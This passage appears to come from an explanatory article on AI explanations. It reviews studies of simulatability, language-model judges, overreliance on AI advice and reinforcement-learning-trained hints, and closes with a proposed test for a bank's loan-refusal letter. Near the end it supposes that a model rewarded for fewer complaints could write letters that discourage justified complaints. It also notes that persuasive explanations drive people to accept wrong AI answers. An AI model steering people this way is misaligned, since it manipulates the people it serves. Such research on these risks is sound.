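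Simulation also lets researchers compare very different kinds of explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared attributions with self-explanations. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows the range of gains in exactly correct predictions across the three models, in percentage points.

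| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence with the highest attribution | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attributions that a language model rewrote in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The word with the highest attribution | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A single word gave the judge too little context, and fluent rewriting added almost nothing. A bank that asks a chatbot to polish its list of reasons should therefore check that the polished version is as informative as the original.

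The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret. Reasoning by the model Llama improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved those of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the gain must have come from what the reasoning revealed about the passage, which all the models had read. Step-by-step reasoning also had no advantage in the StrategyQA experiment, so the ranking probably depends on the task.

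Tools that read a model's internal activity did worse in a test reported in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations, then edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Google's Gemma model misdescribed the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

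An AI agent then had to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with any of three internal tools than with the conversation alone. One of these tools, the natural language autoencoder, turns activations into paragraphs. The paragraphs almost always mentioned both the thing the researchers had edited and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The same tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a hidden behaviour into a model. Still, this result supports the earlier point that an explanation can identify the relevant parts and leave the reader to work out how they are connected.

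### When a language model takes the test

Most of these experiments used language models to make the predictions, because tests with people are slow and expensive. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that these models can predict well without using the explanation.

The judges had to predict the labels that a classifier had given to texts, such as the profession of the person in a short biography. The classifier was right about half of the texts and wrong about the other half, so a judge that ignored the classifier and always gave the true label would score 0.5. Judges who knew only the names of the classes, and had seen no explanations or examples of the classifier's answers, scored more than 0.7 on several sets of texts. To reach 0.7, they must have correctly predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4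 = 0.7.

Explanations then changed the scores very little. When the classes were dentist, physician and surgeon, one method described the concept for dentists with words like "teeth" and "dentistry", while another used "scholarship" and "professor". Judges averaged 0.712 with either method.

An earlier study had tried to prevent this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1". However, Poché and colleagues showed that, with these labels, the best-scoring explanation revealed which profession each label stood for but nothing about how the classifier worked.

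Model judges can also differ from people in prior knowledge. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) used language models in place of the participants in an existing study, and on one task they did so well without advice that advice could hardly improve their results. In Hong and Roth's StrategyQA experiment, the judge made the same yes-or-no prediction as people only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guesses. A bank could use a language model to reject bad drafts of its letter, but it needs people to test the final version.

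### Whether people make better decisions

A loan officer can be good at predicting what the AI will recommend and still follow it when it is wrong. This is called overreliance, and researchers usually measure it as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. The opposite mistake, underreliance, is rejecting an answer that is right. Overall accuracy can hide both, because an explanation that makes people agree with everything will improve their results if the AI is usually right.

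Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in many studies where explanations had seemed to help, the AI was much more accurate than the people, who would have done better still by always agreeing with it. They therefore chose tasks on which the AI and people were about equally accurate, and tested 1,626 people. In one task, judging beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Across the tasks, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. People also rated explanations written by experts as more useful, but did not make better decisions with them.

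*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In five experiments with 731 people, an AI suggested the exit of a maze and was wrong one time in five. Its explanation highlighted the route, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. This reduced overreliance in large mazes, where tracing a highlighted line is much easier than finding a route. It made no difference in small mazes that people could easily solve. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help in medium-sized mazes because they were tedious to follow. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

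### A test with arguments and shapes

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested several kinds of help on university students in science and technology subjects. One experiment used ten questions about logical arguments from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 answered six correctly and four incorrectly. The researchers divided 80 students into four equal groups and showed all of them the AI's answers.

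| What the group saw besides the AI's answer | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Only the group with the language model's explanations did better than the 60% students would have scored by always following the AI. Since the AI was right on six questions in ten, each group's accuracy is 0.6 times the third column plus 0.4 times the fourth. The explanations raised accuracy by 24 points over the answer alone. Students gained 16 of those points (0.6 × 26.7) by following the AI more often when it was right, and 8 (0.4 × 20) by answering correctly more often when it was wrong.

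This is better than the usual result because the explanations reduced both kinds of mistake. But students still corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors. The remaining failures may not all be overreliance, since some students may have rejected the AI's answer and then chosen another wrong one.

The expert explanations came from the study by Bansal and colleagues, which limited them to two sentences, so it is unclear whether the language model's explanations worked better because of their content or because they were more detailed.

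The other two experiments used visual puzzles, in which students looked for the missing picture in a grid of shapes. The researchers divided 100 students into five groups of 20, and the AI was again right on six puzzles in ten. Students working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The groups that saw the AI's answer scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference between those who saw only the answer and those who also saw an explanation, a heatmap or probabilities. Students who read a language model's explanation solved only 16.2% of the puzzles the AI got wrong, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. This difference was not statistically significant, but it went in the opposite direction from the LSAT result.

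In the remaining experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5), but rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers can compare a written explanation directly with a written argument, but have to translate the explanation into shapes to check a puzzle. The two tasks also differed in the AI models used and the quality of the explanations, so the experiments can't show which difference mattered.

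### When explanations cause overreliance

Other recent studies are closer to what Bansal and colleagues found. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make judgments such as whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their accuracy.

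In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant change. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because their effect did not differ detectably between correct and wrong advice.

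The maze and LSAT experiments suggest that an explanation is likely to reduce overreliance if checking it takes much less work than doing the task, a wrong answer produces a visible flaw in the explanation, and the person has a reason to check. Otherwise, people may take a fluent explanation as a sign that the AI is competent and skip the check.

A loan officer cannot check an explanation like "This applicant's overall profile suggests a higher risk." A specific reason, such as "We deducted 3 points for a payment missed 14 months ago," is better, especially with the payment record beside it, because the officer can see within seconds whether the date is right. *Is That Clear?* cites similar evidence from chatbots, where explanations made people rely more on the answers but sources helped them reject wrong ones. The explanation also has to be faithful, meaning that it gives the actual reasons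 for the decision. If it gave a plausible story about the applicant's job instead, the officer would have no reason to look for a wrong date in the payment records.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two main ways of reducing overreliance. One is to help people understand the AI and how reliable it is, through explanations or statements of certainty. The other is to make them consider the evidence for themselves. A bank could do this by having officers record their own view before seeing the AI's. This may take time and reduce goodwill. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which such measures also made people reject more correct answers.

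### Training explanations on human decisions

Developers could train a model to write explanations that lead users to better decisions. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, using a task in which people judge whether a person or an AI wrote a short online post. The explanations were hints that began with "Look for" and did not state a verdict.

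1. The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who had read hints by ordinary language models. Only 51.3% of the decisions were right, about the same as guessing.
2. They trained a small model to predict, from a post and its hints, how likely people were to answer "AI".
3. They trained the language model Qwen 3.6 to write new hints, and rewarded it according to q, the predicted probability that a person would answer correctly:

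Reward = 1 + log q, but never less than −5

A hint with q = 0.5 scores about 0.3 and one with q = 0.1 scores about −1.3, so the training strongly discourages hints that lead most people to the wrong answer.

In a new experiment with 693 people, those who read these hints were right an estimated 63.7% of the time. The best alternative used the same method but replaced the volunteers with a language model imitating them, and people who read its hints were right 55.1% of the time. The model itself was right 76.4% of the time, so it was a poor guide to what people find difficult. When the training used an AI judge's preferences between hints, accuracy was 51.0%.

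The hints improved decisions, but they didn't explain any model's decision. They may also have taught people less than the scores suggest, because the wording of a hint can give away the answer. In one post, a person starting a new job was "pumped but pretty nervous too". A hint could call this phrase neatly balanced, which implies that an AI wrote it, or informal and emotional, which implies that a person did.

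The method also depends on what the developer rewards. Shu and colleagues mention earlier systems that chose explanations to make people agree with the AI. If a bank rewarded its model for letters that led to fewer complaints, the letters could discourage justified complaints too.

### A small test for the bank

To test its refusal letter, the bank could recruit people who have applied for loans before and divide them randomly into three groups. One group learns only the applicant's details and the decision. Another also gets the new letter. The third instead gets a letter of the same length about responsible lending in general, to check whether any official-looking text would have the same effect. If the bank already uses a letter, it should add a fourth group that gets the current letter.

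Everyone then predicts the bank's decision in new cases. These should include cases that people with common false beliefs would get wrong. The bank could start with these four, each with one missed payment:

| Income | Debt | Payment missed | Score and decision | Prediction if only 12 months count | Prediction if one missed payment always means refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40,000 | €20,000 | 20 months ago | 3, refusal | Approval | Refusal |
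| €40,000 | €20,000 | 30 months ago | 6, approval | Approval | Refusal |
| €40,000 | €10,000 | 14 months ago | 4, approval | Approval | Refusal |
| €30,000 | None | 14 months ago | 3, refusal | Approval | Refusal |

Someone with either false belief gets two of the four predictions right, which is no better than guessing, and their mistakes show which belief they hold. The bank should also ask people how confident they are in each prediction and, at the end, what they think the rule is. The letter is doing harm if it makes people more confident but not more accurate.

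A test with more people can detect smaller differences between groups. Suppose each person's share of correct predictions typically differs from their group's average by 20 percentage points. With 20 people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2 × 20² ÷ 20) = 6.3 points, so a difference of less than about 13 points could easily be chance. With 50 people in each group, the standard error falls to 4 points and that threshold to about 8.

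Loan officers need a different test, because they have to decide whether to follow the AI. The bank could give them 20 files, including 8 for which the AI's recommendation is wrong in a way the officer could discover. For example, a file might contain a receipt for a payment that the AI counts as missed. Some officers would work without the AI, some would see only its recommendation, and some would also see the explanation. The bank should report separately how often officers follow right recommendations and how often they correct wrong ones.

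The bank then has to adjust the results, because the AI is wrong much more often in the test than in daily use. Suppose the AI is right in 60% of the test cases, and officers who see the explanation follow 90% of its right recommendations and correct 50% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy in the test is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74%, compared with 60% if they always agreed with the AI. If the AI is right 95% of the time in daily use, the same officers would be right 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 50 = 88% of the time, compared with 95% if they always agreed. The bank would then need an explanation that also helps officers recognise when the AI is right.
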